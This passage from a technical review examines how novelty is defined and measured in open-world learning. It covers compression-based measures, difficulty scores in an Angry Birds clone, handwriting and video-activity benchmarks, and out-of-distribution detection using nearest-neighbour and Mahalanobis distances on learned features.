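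The ideal version of this measure uses Kolmogorov complexity. The complexity K(*s*) of a string *s* is the length of the shortest program that outputs it, and K(*y*|*x*) is the length of the shortest program that outputs *y* when given *x*. Drawing on François Chollet's work on measuring intelligence, Alspector divides K(new program | old program) by K(new program). The ratio is near 0 when the old program already contains almost everything the agent needs and near 1 when it hardly helps.

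K is uncomputable. Running every short program to find the shortest one that prints the string doesn't work, because some programs run forever and there is no general method for telling which will eventually stop and print it. A compression program such as gzip can only give an upper limit on K, since it may miss patterns that a better program would exploit.

Alspector therefore discusses practical substitutes, including the normalized compression distance. To calculate it, a program compresses two files separately and then joined together. It subtracts the smaller of the separate compressed sizes from the compressed size of the joined file, then divides the result by the larger of the separate sizes.

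For example, suppose two files compress to 1,000 and 1,200 bytes. If the joined file compresses to 1,300 bytes, the files share most of their content and the distance is 300/1,200, or 0.25. If it compresses to 2,200 bytes, compressing the files together saves no space and the distance is 1.

The Representation Edit Distance applies similar reasoning to compressed descriptions of an agent's model, such as a graph of facts and the relations between them. It divides the edit distance between the old and new descriptions by the length of the new one. In Alspector's example, knowing that the coronavirus was an infectious disease was enough to recommend quarantine and hand washing, but developing a vaccine required adding the virus's molecular structure to the graph.

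The paper suggests that the difference in length between the two descriptions could be used in place of the edits. This can miss a novelty. If gravity falls from 9.8 to 4.9, the agent has to correct its model, but the new number takes up as much space as the old one, so the difference in length is zero. Counting edits directly would detect the correction, but would give the same count for a change from 9.8 to 9.9.

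Alspector offers only notional examples and leaves testing to future work. The measure also requires the agent's model after adaptation, so it cannot help an agent decide whether to adapt. And it needs descriptions that are close to the shortest possible and whose parts have a stable meaning. Facts in a graph can have a stable meaning. For neural networks, Alspector suggests compressing the connection strengths before and after training, but two networks can compute the same function with their units in a different order. Comparing their connections one by one would then show many edits even though the agent had learned nothing new.

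### Difficulty in Angry Birds

In the video game Angry Birds, the player uses a slingshot to fire birds at pigs sheltered by structures of wood, ice and stone. Researchers at the Australian National University used a clone of the game to measure how hard a novelty is to detect and how hard it is to cope with.

*The Difficulty of Novelty Detection in Open-World Physical Domains* (Pinto, Xue and colleagues, 2021) studies how hard it is to detect novel objects that look normal but have an altered physical property. A player can discover these objects only by making them move. The paper's program works out which objects a bird can reach, which others would move as a result, and whether that movement would reveal the altered property. For example, a change in friction shows when a block slides but not when it drops from above.

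The program then calculates two scores from 0 (easy) to 1 (hard). The probabilistic score starts with the share of reachable targets that would reveal nothing. If no target would reveal anything, the program simulates the most informative shot, which is the one that moves the largest number of potentially novel objects, and adds the share for the next bird. It then divides the total by the number of birds. Suppose there are three birds, no target reveals anything with the first, and three of the four targets reveal nothing with the second. The score is (1 + 0.75)/3, or 0.58. The best-shot score assumes that the player always takes the most informative shot, and it is the share of birds used before the novelty shows. In the example, if the second bird's best shot reveals the novelty, the score is 1/3.

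Pinto and colleagues tested the average of the two scores on 20 volunteers. After practising on ten ordinary levels, the volunteers played 15 levels that contained slow-falling pigs, extra-bouncy wood or unusually tough stone. For all three novelties, the share of players who noticed was highest on the easy levels, which had low scores, and lowest on the hard levels, which had high scores. Everyone noticed the slow-falling pigs on the easy levels, and no one did on the hard ones. The number of shots players needed fitted the predictions less well. For stone, they needed fewer shots on medium levels than on easy ones, partly because some players fired extra shots to confirm what they had seen.

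These scores measure how exposed a change is, not how large it is, so doubling an object's mass produces the same score as tripling it. Computing them requires knowing in advance which objects are novel and in what way, which an evaluator knows but an agent does not. It also requires the outline, position and material of every object, which a feature vector for the whole screen does not list.

Nikonova, Xue and colleagues (*Measuring Difficulty of Novelty Reaction*, 2022) measure how hard it is to complete a level after a novelty appears. They object that the CartPole measure needs an optimal agent, which can be hard to obtain, and use 50 randomly initialized agents instead. The agents play each level with and without the novelty, and the program records every successful sequence of shots. It then matches each old solution to the nearest new one, adds up the differences, and adjusts for the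 number of solutions gained or lost.

The resulting "distance" can be negative, as it was for four of the 12 novelties tested, so it is not a dissimilarity function in the framework's sense. Nikonova and colleagues classed values up to 0 as easy, up to 0.3 as medium and anything higher as hard. They ran agents designed to handle novelty on more than 1,000 levels per novelty. The agents passed 39.5% of the levels with easy novelties, 38.7% with medium ones and 22.1% with hard ones, so the measure separated hard novelties from the rest but barely separated easy from medium.

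It was less reliable for individual novelties. Two of the medium ones lowered the pass rate by 19 and 17 percentage points, while two of the three hard ones lowered it by only 13 and 10. Across all 12 novelties, the correlation between the distance and the change in pass rate is about −0.70, but it weakens to −0.26 without the two that changed the pass rate most.

To test adaptation, *NovPhy* selects novelties that affect performance by changing the solution to a task. An agent can then detect a novelty by noticing that the usual solution has stopped working. A moderate change to CartPole's push force would not qualify.

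Nikonova and colleagues' method needs both versions of the world in a form that agents can replay thousands of times, an automatic check for success, and a task that random play sometimes solves. It does not need a model of the physics or a list of objects. It cannot be applied to a collection of encoded images alone, because the collection includes no actions to try or outcomes to check.

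## How have the definitions been applied to images, handwriting and video?

The CartPole measure compares the results of the same push in two worlds, so it cannot be applied to collections of images, which an agent cannot act on. In slides for VPLOW, a workshop on visual perception in an open world, the presenter separates "activity domains", where an agent acts on its surroundings, from "perceptual domains", where it only has to recognise what it senses. For perceptual domains, researchers have mostly replaced the simulator with human-assigned labels.

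Image classification is the simplest case. The images come in no meaningful order and the agent only names a class, so its internal state can be the class it names. Shrivastava, Kumar and colleagues wrote the chapter on image classification in Boult and colleagues' 2024 book. Prijatelj and colleagues' 2021 handwriting study extends the theory for images.

### What fills each slot

Prijatelj, Grieggs and colleagues (2022), in *Human Activity Recognition in an Open World*, later applied the framework to video clips of people doing things such as walking a dog or ironing hair. The two studies fill the framework's slots as follows:

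| Slot | Handwriting | Human activity |
|---|---|---|
| World state | A handwritten page | An activity |
| Perceptual operator | A camera, optionally followed by feature extraction | A video camera |
| Experience | The training set, plus indirect information from the validation data | The videos so far, possibly in a limited buffer |
| World dissimilarity | Labels | Labels, as an approximation |
| Observation dissimilarity | Euclidean or another suitable distance | Usually the difference in pixel values |
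| Agent's own test | A classifier with an "unknown" option | A classifier with an "unknown" option |

The handwriting paper's formal definition of world dissimilarity mentions a distance and a threshold that depends on the probability distribution of the data. In the experiments, however, the labels alone determine what is novel. The paper also states that dissimilarity comes from the confusion matrix, a table comparing the agent's answers with the correct ones. But this table measures the agent's mistakes, which the framework calls regret, and the paper uses it for regret too. Neither version gives a function that measures how different two pages are.

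The choice of observation dissimilarity is just as open. The agent's designers can use "Euclidean distance or whichever distance measure suits the observational space".

The activity paper also changes what experience means. If the record of experience is a buffer of limited size, "forgotten states will be deemed novel if encountered again", whereas in the original framework, forgetting a state does not make it novel again.

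### Handwriting

Prijatelj and colleagues built an agent to transcribe a line of text and identify its writer and the document's general appearance, such as clean or antique paper. They used two collections of scanned handwriting, IAM in English and RIMES in French.

A neural network transcribed the handwriting, with one extra output for unknown characters. A line counted as novel if this output appeared anywhere in its transcript. The network transcribed 94.9% of characters correctly and correctly classified 96.6% of lines as novel or ordinary. But it was trained on crossed-out words and some accented French letters labelled "novel", so it had already been given examples of what it was supposed to detect.

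For writers and appearances, the agent turned each line into a feature vector and passed it to an Extreme Value Machine (EVM), a classifier that uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the probability that an input belongs to each known class. If the highest probability fell below a threshold, the agent classified the line as novel. The researchers chose the threshold that made misses and false alarms as equal as possible on the training and validation data. Choosing the threshold this way requires some of those data to be novel.

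They compared four sets of features. "Mean HOG" averages a histogram of the directions of edges across the line, and "10-mean HOG" adds separate averages for ten consecutive parts of it. ResNet50 is an image network trained on ordinary photographs. The fourth set came from the agent's own transcription network. The table gives the share of lines that the agent correctly sorted into novel and ordinary:

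| Features | Writers, training data | Writers, test data | Appearances, test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean HOG | 98.9% | 87.5% | 63.9% |
| 10-mean HOG | 99.0% | 44.3% | 57.5% |
| ResNet50 | 100.0% | 42.3% | 6.3% |
| Transcription network | 100.0% | 43.8% | 43.5% |

With the learned features, the EVM separated known from novel writers almost perfectly on the training data but did worse than chance on new lines of handwriting. Prijatelj and colleagues suggest this is because photographs have little in common with handwriting and a transcription network treats a writer's style as noise. They also had to compress the transcription network's features to fit them into memory, which probably discarded useful information. The comparison is therefore not a fair test of learned features in general, but it shows that a dissimilarity function can perform well on training data and still fail on new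 data.

The 87.5% figure also needs some caution. RIMES doesn't identify its writers, so the researchers labeled all its pages "unknown writer" and split them at random between training and test data. The same French writer may therefore appear in both. Under the framework's rule, that writer's test pages would not be novel. An agent could also score well by distinguishing the two collections rather than individual writers.

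### The 55,000 tests

A second experiment used only the mean HOG features. The agent trained on lines from 50 writers, plus some examples of unknown writers and altered backgrounds. It then received streams of 512, 768 or 1,024 lines. Each stream began with ordinary lines from the 50 writers and later mixed in new writers, altered letters, new pens or new backgrounds.

Prijatelj and colleagues varied the type of novelty, its difficulty, when it started, how common it was, how it was spread over the stream, and the length of the stream, which gave 3,888 combinations of settings. They built about 5,500 tests from these combinations and ran each in ten different orders, for a total of about 55,000 runs.

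The agent transcribed 82% of characters correctly in ordinary lines and 62% in novel ones, and its accuracy in naming the writer fell from 72% to 22%. Separate programs with no means of handling novelty transcribed only 47% of characters correctly in novel lines, but they correctly named the writer of an ordinary line 99% of the time. The agent's ability to answer "unknown" may therefore have led it to miss many writers it knew.

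Detection depended heavily on the type of background. The agent detected at least 98% of lines with blue backgrounds, crinkled paper or random noise, but only 59% of those with shaded boxes around the words and 40% of those on antique paper. Its training data contained similar boxes and antique paper. Under the framework's rule, a background close to one in the record should have a small minimum dissimilarity, yet the tests counted the lines with boxes and those on antique paper as novel.

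The size of a change also didn't reliably predict whether it would be detected. A small slant was detected more often (86%) than a large slant to the right (79%), perhaps because some of the known writers already slanted their writing to the right. A large slant to the left was detected every time.

The researchers also checked whether dissimilarity predicts detection. They described each writer by hand-designed measures such as pen pressure, slant, word spacing and character size, then computed each new writer's smallest distance to any known writer, which is the left-hand side of the framework's rule. They expected writers with a larger minimum distance to be easier to detect, but the correlation was only 0.12, so distance accounted for about 1% of the variation in detection. The correlation for pen pressure alone was slightly higher, at 0.14.

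They suggest that the new writers may have been too similar to one another, or that the measures may have missed essential parts of a person's style. If the second explanation is right, the problem is the choice of dissimilarity function.

### Video

The activity study uses Kinetics, a series of YouTube clip collections that grew from 400 activities to 600 and then 700. Prijatelj and colleagues combined them into a benchmark called KOWL-718, with 718 activities, 630,524 training clips and 68,849 test clips.

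The benchmark has an initial stage with 409 activities, followed by ten more stages that each add between 14 and 46 new ones. At each stage:

1. The system receives new clips without labels. Some show activities it knows and others show activities it has no name for.
2. It names the activity in each clip or answers "unknown", and the evaluator marks its answers.
3. It lists the clips whose labels it would most like to see.
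4. The evaluator reveals all, half or none of the labels, and the system updates itself.

The researchers used two encoders, the convolutional network X3D and the transformer TimeSformer. Both had trained on the 400 original activities before the researchers froze them, so only the later parts of the system could change. The feature vector came from the layer just before the final classification.

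They compared three detectors on these vectors: a small neural network, GMM-FINCH and the EVM. The neural network labeled a clip "unknown" when its highest class probability fell below a threshold, which they set by accepting 10% error on ordinary clips. GMM-FINCH grouped each activity's feature vectors into clusters and labeled a clip "unknown" when the clip was too improbable under all of them.

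They tried the EVM only on the original activities. With TimeSformer's features, its correlation with the correct labels was 0.49 on the test clips (0 is chance and 1 is perfect), compared with 0.72 for the small network after one pass through the training data. They dropped the EVM because of its lower correlation and its running time, but acknowledge that it might have detected novelty better in the later stages.

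The small network was the better novelty detector of the remaining two, though Prijatelj and colleagues say its performance "leaves much to be desired". When GMM-FINCH received all the labels, it classified nearly every clip as known. Doing so can produce high accuracy because most clips show known activities. In the sixth of the added stages, 4,892 test clips showed known activities and 163 showed new ones, so a program that always outputs "known" would be right 96.8% of the time without detecting any novelty.

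When it received no labels after the initial stage, GMM-FINCH had the opposite tendency and often classified clips as unknown. This gave it the fastest reaction to novelty. The benchmark measures reaction speed by counting the clips before the first detection, so a program that classified every clip as unknown would get a perfect score.

Even when the systems received every label, they got worse at recognizing activities over the stages. The researchers attribute this to the frozen encoders, whose features did not generalize well to activities outside the original 400. X3D and TimeSformer date from 2020 and 2021, so these scores can't be used to predict how well current video encoders would perform.

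### Labels in place of a dissimilarity

If *y(w)* is the label of a world state, both studies in effect use this function:

$$D_w(w,\check{w}) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } y(w) = y(\check{w}) \\ 1 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Any threshold from 0 up to, but not including, 1 gives the same results, so the threshold needs no tuning. The minimum dissimilarity over the experience is also easy to compute, because a program only checks whether the new label is in a list. This removes most of the obstacles to computing world novelty, but only by reducing it to "a class that is not in the list".

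A change without its own label then does not count as novel. In an example from the activity paper, a clip shows someone walking three dogs at once. According to the paper, the sight of three dogs together may be new, but the activity is still "walking the dog", so a system that reports a novel activity has made an error.

The same change can also be novel in one study and not in the other. In the handwriting study's appearance task, inverted colours were a new class the agent had to detect. In the activity study, they were a "nuisance" that a good system should ignore, because a clip of someone dancing still shows dancing when its colours are inverted. The researchers also rotated, flipped and blurred the clips, and recognition got worse, most of all with rotation and inverted colours. A distance between images can match both studies' treatment of inverted colours only if it depends on the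 task, as the framework allows.

Judgments of novelty are harder to defend when they depend on how people name things. Some clips had the label "brushing hair" in the first Kinetics collection and "combing hair" in a later one. For a system that has only the first label, "combing hair" would count as a novel class, even though the clips are the same. KOWL-718 avoids this by applying the most recent label throughout, although that convention is also a human choice.

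In most of the activity results, a class also counts as novel until the system has received its label. If the evaluator reveals no labels, an activity from the first added stage is still novel in later stages, no matter how many clips of it the system has processed. Prijatelj and colleagues distinguish this from novelty to the evaluator, which depends on what has already appeared and is therefore closer to the framework's definition.

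Labels also can't express degrees of novelty. Kitware (2024), a software company, added an EVM to programs that find objects in images. In one satellite picture, the program classified a bus as a small car but gave it a high novelty score. In its slides, Kitware calls this correct because the bus is either a new variant of small car or a new type of vehicle. With labels as the oracle, only a new type would count as novel. In another test, Kitware trained the program on eight classes and left out buoys to make them novel. In one problematic image, most objects received high novelty scores even though they belonged to known classes.

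The argument for using labels is that an evaluation needs a ground truth. In the handwriting paper, Prijatelj and colleagues argue that nobody can assess how an agent copes with world novelty unless the experiment defines that novelty. In the activity paper, they accept that the true world dissimilarity is "never truly known" and treat labelled examples as samples from an oracle. Labels at least record a human judgement about which differences matter, whereas comparing pixels would register every change of light or camera angle.

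They don't treat the labels as a complete oracle. If some labels are missing or their frequencies don't match the real world, the oracle has to supply the missing knowledge or reweight the examples. A deployed agent has no such help. *Automatic Open World Reliability Assessment* (Jafarzadeh, 2021) proposes monitoring the distribution of a classifier's scores, because an operator has no labels with which to measure its accuracy directly during use. *A Review of Open-World Learning and Steps Toward Open-World Learning Without Labels* (2020) describes agents that form new classes from unlabelled images. In tests on the scale of ImageNet, a very large image collection, agents that actively managed the images they could not yet classify did better than simple combinations of standard components.

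An evaluator doesn't need class labels if the world is simulated. Tufts University's *Project Overview* describes NovelCraft, a dataset from a modified version of the video game Minecraft. With each image, it stores a complete description of the objects and artificial agents in the world, including their positions and orientations. An evaluator could use these records to calculate a graded world dissimilarity, though someone would still have to decide how to weigh a metre of distance against a change of object. The records also show when a novel object is out of view. Only a few images in the novel episodes contain a novel object, so if every image in those episodes were labelled "novel", most of the labelled images would not show one.

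Labels are therefore a reasonable standard for testing whether a system finds new classes. But a high score against them is only weak evidence that the system's internal distances approximate $D_w$, because labels don't include distances to compare against.

### Where the encoder belongs

The handwriting paper's definitions allow feature extraction inside the perceptual operator, but the paper also lists feature extraction among the agent's own modules. It describes observation novelty and agent novelty as equivalent in its experiments because it treats the predicted label as the state.

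The activity paper more definitely assigns the encoder to the agent, because its template for a system consists of feature extraction, classification and novelty recognition. Observation dissimilarity is then usually computed by comparing pixels. An appendix makes an exception for "smart cameras" that output an encoding instead of a picture. For these, cosine similarity between encodings can provide the observation dissimilarity. Moving the same network from a computer into the camera would thus turn an agent novelty into an observation novelty, even though all the computed values would stay the same.

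The cause of a missed novelty depends on whether feature extraction belongs to the perceptual operator or to the agent. In the 55,000 tests, the agent detected only 33% of lines with inverted letters. Histograms of edge directions usually ignore which side of an edge is darker, so inverting the letters may hardly have changed their feature vectors. If the histogram is part of the perceptual operator, the inversion was close to imperceptible, and the remedy is a better sensor. If it is part of the agent, the camera recorded the inversion and the agent's software discarded it.

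The second reading fits the framework's wording better, because the perceptual operator covers only processing outside the agent. In both studies, the researchers chose the features as part of building the agent and could have replaced them without changing the camera. The distances between feature vectors are therefore best understood as part of the agent's response, and neither study has an independent standard for observation novelty. Prijatelj and colleagues note that most labelled activity datasets include no assessment of the recordings' noise or quality, and that adding one would require several human annotations for each clip.

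Whether the encoder counts as part of the perceptual operator or part of the agent also matters when someone retrains it. If it is part of the perceptual operator, retraining changes the observations, so a scene that the camera has shown many times could become an observation novelty when its new feature vector is compared with the old ones. If it is part of the agent, retraining changes only the agent's response. The activity study avoided this problem by freezing its encoders, although it describes encoders that adapt as new activities appear as the ideal.

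Even with a fixed encoder, designers must choose which layer supplies the feature vector. Prijatelj and colleagues describe a trade-off between early and late layers. Early layers retain more of the input, so irrelevant changes can trigger false alarms. Layers close to the final classification keep mainly what distinguishes the known classes and may have lost the information needed to detect a new one.

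## Can distance between learned features serve as the dissimilarity function?

A class label shows only whether two inputs belong together, but a computer can calculate how far apart any two feature vectors are, and it doesn't need the world state to do so. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* defines novelty directly in these terms. If h(x) is the agent's internal representation of an input x, the degree of novelty of x is

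$$\mu\big(h(x),h(D)\big)=\min_i\,\mu\big(h(x),h(D^i)\big)$$

where $D^i$ contains the training examples of class *i* and μ is a novelty score. For classes that follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution, the paper suggests using the distance from the class mean.

The agent has access to everything this definition uses, because the record consists of the agent's own representations. In the framework's terms, it defines agent novelty, so a change that the encoder discards cannot count as novel.

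The minimum here is over classes, whereas Boult and colleagues take it over individual states. In one of their examples, an agent has a class called "animal" that contains dogs and chickens, and then encounters a tiger. They count the tiger as novel because the agent has never seen one, even if it ends up in the "animal" class. But if the dogs and chickens form two separate clusters, the class mean lies between them, where there may be no examples. A tiger could then be closer to the mean than any dog is. Comparing the tiger with each stored dog and chicken avoids this problem.

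### Distance to stored neighbours

The most direct way to apply the rule is to store every feature vector. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, did so as follows:

1. Run every training image through a trained network and take the feature vector from the layer before the final classification.
2. Divide each vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
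3. Do the same with the new image, and calculate its Euclidean distance to every stored vector.
4. Sort the distances. The *k*-th smallest, $r_k$, is the score, and the image counts as novel if $r_k$ exceeds a threshold.

With *k* = 1, this is the minimum-over-experience rule. But Sun and colleagues used *k* = 50 for CIFAR-10 (50,000 small training images in ten classes) and *k* = 1,000 for ImageNet-1k (about 1.28 million training photographs in 1,000 classes). On ImageNet, *k* = 1,000 worked best.

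A larger *k* changes what counts as novel. With *k* = 1,000, an image needs a thousand close matches instead of one to be ordinary, so a scene that the agent has seen a hundred times can still be novel. A larger *k* protects against accidents in the record, such as a corrupted image, but it makes frequency matter even when the description of the world leaves frequency out.

Studies of these scores usually report a detector's miss rate, which is the share of novel inputs it accepts as ordinary, when its threshold accepts 95% of ordinary inputs (a 5% false-alarm rate). The studies call this miss rate the false positive rate because they treat "ordinary" as the positive answer.

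In the ImageNet tests, Sun and colleagues' detector missed 38% of the novel images when it divided each feature vector by its length, and nearly all of them when it didn't. The ordinary images had longer feature vectors than the novel ones, so without this step two ordinary images could be far apart even if their vectors pointed in similar directions.

Once all vectors have length 1, Euclidean distance also ranks inputs in the same order as cosine similarity, because

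$$\lVert u-v\rVert^2 = 2-2\cos\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *u* and *v*. Unlike 1 minus the cosine, this distance satisfies the triangle inequality. For arrows at 0, 45 and 90 degrees, the two shorter distances are 0.77 each, and their sum of 1.53 exceeds the 1.41 between the first arrow and the third. Exact search methods that rely on the triangle inequality therefore work. The identity condition still fails for the original vectors, since two that differ only in length get a distance of zero.

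### Mahalanobis distance

Features may vary widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, and Euclidean distance ignores this. The Mahalanobis distance divides by the variation. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, describe the usual procedure. It estimates the mean feature vector $\mu_c$ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary around their class means and how they vary together. The score of a new feature vector *z* is

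$$\min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)$$

This is the square of the distance, which ranks inputs in the same order as the distance itself.

Suppose there is one class, with its mean at (0, 0) and two uncorrelated features whose variances are 4 and 0.25. The Euclidean distance from the mean is 3 for the point (3, 0) and 2 for (0, 2), so the first point ranks as more novel. Mahalanobis distance reverses the ranking because it accounts for the features' standard deviations, which are 2 and 0.5. The first point is 1.5 standard deviations from the mean and the second is 4. With a threshold of 2.5, only (3, 0) is novel under Euclidean distance, and only (0, 2) is novel under Mahalanobis distance.

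This removes the dependence on units that caused the problem in the cart example, as any division by the spread of the stored data does, but it can give a large weight to a feature that has little to do with the task.

New examples also change the means and covariance used to compute the Mahalanobis score, so a state can become novel again, which cannot happen with a fixed dissimilarity function.

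#### Subtracting what the classes share

*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) showed how the score can fail when novel inputs resemble ordinary ones. The researchers trained a network on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 and used images from CIFAR-10, which has different classes, as the novel inputs. Only the 120 directions in feature space with the greatest variance separated the two datasets. The other directions added similar amounts to every image's score, which obscured the difference.

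Mahalanobis distance can miss an input that is novel in only one direction when there are many features. If 768 features follow a Gaussian distribution, the squared Mahalanobis distance of an ordinary input from its class mean averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. A novel input that lies 5 standard deviations from the mean in one direction adds only 25 to this average, which is less than the ordinary variation.

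Ren and colleagues' relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts $M_0(z)$, the squared distance of *z* from the mean of the whole training set, calculated with the covariance of the whole set:

$$\min_c\,\big[M_c(z)-M_0(z)\big]$$

Here $M_c(z)$ is the squared distance from the mean of class *c*. In directions where the classes do not differ, the two terms nearly cancel. In the CIFAR experiment, the relative score raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen novel input gets a higher novelty score than a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing gives 50%. The relative score lost this advantage with a large pretrained network fine-tuned on CIFAR-100, where it reached 93.1% and the plain score reached 94.4%.

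The subtraction can produce a negative score, so the result is not a dissimilarity function in the framework's sense. The means of 100 classes can also differ in at most 99 directions, so with 768 features the two terms cancel completely in at least 669 directions. An input could move any distance along those directions without changing its score.

That loses a guarantee from *Towards Open World Recognition* (Bendale and Boult, 2014). Bendale and Boult define open space risk as the share of the region accepted as a known class that lies far from every training example. They prove that if a recognition score falls as distance from the training data grows, some threshold makes this risk as small as desired. The proof allows linear transformations of the feature space, so it covers the plain Mahalanobis distance. But a threshold strict enough to remove the risk entirely may accept little beyond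 the training examples. The proof also doesn't cover the encoder, which is not linear and may place a very different image close to a familiar one.

Low-variance directions can also be useful. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, recalculated the score using only some of the directions. For one vision transformer, the score worked best when it used mainly the directions with the least variance, the opposite of what Ren and colleagues found in their network.

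#### The length of the vectors

Müller and Hein found that vector length also causes problems for Mahalanobis distance. They tested networks on NINCO, a collection of images checked to ensure that none shows an ImageNet class. SwinV2-B classified 87.1% of ImageNet images correctly but missed 58.2% of the novel images, while a vision transformer with 84.5% accuracy missed only 31.3%.

In SwinV2-B, images with shorter feature vectors scored as more ordinary, whether or not they were novel. Single-colour images, such as plain black ones, produce weak responses in a network and hence short vectors, so they often scored as ordinary. Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance. It cut SwinV2-B's miss rate on NINCO to 31.3%. Over 44 networks and five test collections, the average miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9%, and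 all but three networks improved.

Normalising also made the threshold more consistent across classes. SwinV2-B's false alarms came from 634 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes before normalisation and 728 after it. If a given score meant the same thing for every class, the false alarms should have come from nearly all 1,000.

Nearest neighbours had a worse average, 48.9%, and did worse than Mahalanobis++ on all 44 networks. But nearest neighbours clearly beat Mahalanobis distance in Sun and colleagues' ImageNet tests, which used different networks and different novel images, so neither score has a general advantage.

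Janiak and colleagues go further and divide each vector by its length raised to a power β. Setting β = 0 leaves the vector unchanged, and β = 1 gives it length 1. The best β varied between networks and test collections and was sometimes negative, which makes long vectors even longer. Choosing β for each network using only ordinary data gave an average miss rate of 35.3% across 12 networks, compared with 36.0% for β = 1 and 37.2% for β = 0. The gain over plain normalisation is small, but always normalising isn't safe, since it raised the miss rate from 35.7% to 38.7% for one vision transformer.

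The scores compare with the rule as follows:

| Score | What it keeps of the experience | Relation to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour, *k* = 1 | Every feature vector | Exact match |
| Nearest neighbour, *k* > 1 | Every feature vector | Needs *k* close matches instead of one |
| Cosine distance to class means | One direction per class | Minimum over classes |
| Mahalanobis | Class means and one covariance matrix | Minimum over classes, and D depends on the experience |
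| Relative Mahalanobis | The same, plus the overall mean and covariance | As for Mahalanobis, but D can be negative |
| Mahalanobis++ | Means and covariance of vectors of length 1 | As for Mahalanobis, but blind to length |

### Distances in many dimensions

Image encoders produce hundreds or thousands of features, and in spaces with that many dimensions, the distances between vectors can become nearly equal, an effect called concentration of distances. For example, suppose the features are independent Gaussian numbers with a standard deviation of 1. In two dimensions, the distance between two such vectors averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 768 dimensions, it averages 39.2, with a standard deviation of 1.0. Nearly every stored vector is then about 39 away from a new one, so the nearest is only slightly closer than the others.

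Whether distance from the mean reveals a novelty depends on how many features the novelty changes. The squared distance ordinarily varies by about 39. One feature that moves by 5 standard deviations adds only 25, which is too little to stand out. But if all 768 features move by half a standard deviation, they add 192, almost five times the ordinary variation.

Concentration also produces hubs, which are stored vectors that are the nearest neighbour of very many inputs. In the same example, a stored vector at the exact centre would be about 27.7 from a typical input, while other stored vectors would be about 39.2 away. It would be the nearest neighbour of almost every input and could make many novel ones look ordinary. Using a larger *k* limits the effect of a single hub. Scaling every vector to length 1 prevents hubs at the centre, but hubs can still form where many vectors point in similar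 directions.

Real features do not follow this Gaussian model closely. Müller and Hein prove that if a class's features were Gaussian, the lengths of its vectors should cluster tightly around one value. When they measured SwinV2-B's 1,024 features, the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

#### How much more experience helps

The number of dimensions also determines how quickly the nearest-neighbour distance shrinks as experience grows. A ball of radius *r* in *d* dimensions has a volume proportional to $r^d$. If there are *n* stored vectors with density *p* around a point, the ball contains about $c\,p\,n\,r^d$ of them, where *c* is a constant. Setting this equal to *k* and solving for *r* gives

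$$r_k \approx \left(\frac{k}{c\,p\,n}\right)^{1/d}$$

For a fixed *k*, the distance therefore shrinks roughly as $n^{-1/d}$. With 100 times more data, it falls by 90% in two dimensions but by less than 5% in 100 dimensions. An agent in a high-dimensional space could collect experience for years, and ordinary inputs would still be almost as far from the record as before.

The *d* in this formula is the intrinsic dimension of the data, which can be smaller than the number of features. For example, an encoder may turn each photograph of a cup on a turntable, lit by a lamp with a dimmer switch, into 768 numbers. Only the angle and the brightness vary, so the feature vectors lie on a curved two-dimensional surface. The nominal dimension is 768, but the intrinsic dimension is 2, and the intrinsic dimension determines how fast the distance shrinks for new photographs of the same cup.

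A photograph of something else will usually lie off the surface. As the record grows, the photograph's distance to the nearest stored vector stops shrinking once it approaches the distance to the surface itself, while ordinary inputs keep getting closer to the record. More experience therefore widens the gap between ordinary and novel inputs, unless the encoder places the novel input on the surface.

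The intrinsic dimension can be estimated from the distances. If doubling the radius around a point includes four times as many neighbours, the data there are about two-dimensional; eight times as many means about three. Janiak and colleagues made a similar estimate for each network from the 50 nearest neighbours of each feature vector. They multiplied it by a measure of how steeply the variation within classes falls from the widest direction to the narrowest. Networks with a lower product tended to miss fewer novel images. The product can be calculated without novel examples, so a high value can give some warning that an encoder is a poor choice for Mahalanobis distance.

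### Storing and searching the experience

The exact rule requires storing the whole record. Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiments use 2,048 features per image, so at four bytes per number, the training set's feature vectors take up about 10.5 gigabytes. A camera running at 30 frames a second would add about 21 gigabytes a day if it stored a vector of this size for each frame. The class means and covariance for Mahalanobis distance take up about 25 megabytes, however long the agent runs.

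Searching takes less time than the number of comparisons suggests. Sun and colleagues' network took about 7.0 milliseconds to process an image without any search, and about 10.5 milliseconds with an exact search of all 1.28 million vectors. Much larger records need approximate search, which may miss the nearest vector and return a farther one. Because this can only overestimate the minimum distance, it can cause false alarms but not missed novelties.

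They also tried keeping a random 1% of the vectors. The miss rate rose only from 38.5% to 39.2%, and the extra search time became negligible. They also reduced *k* from 1,000 to 10 to keep *k*/*n* the same. With that ratio fixed, the formula for $r_k$ predicts nearly the same distance in any number of dimensions. Sampling works for common kinds of image, but a state that occurred once has a 99% chance of being left out of the sample, even though the rule would still count it as ordinary.

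Since any record is a finite sample, some verdicts depend on which examples happened to be in it. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, measured this for a score based mainly on the Euclidean distance to the nearest class mean. They redrew the stored examples 200 times and recorded how much each input's score varied. The main part of their formula for the standard deviation is

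$$T \approx \frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{n_c}}$$

Here σ is the spread of the class in the direction of the new input, and $n_c$ is the number of stored examples of that class. The full formula, which has no adjustable constants, accounted for 82% to 97% of the variation in instability between inputs.

One of their collections covers skin lesions and has between 80 and 4,693 stored examples per class. Suppose σ is 1 and an input's score is 0.1 below the threshold. If its nearest class has 80 examples, *T* is 0.11, and redrawing the stored examples would reverse the verdict about 19% of the time. If the class has 4,693 examples, *T* is 0.015 and a reversal is practically impossible. The score is the same in both cases, so the distance alone is not enough to tell which verdict is likely to change.

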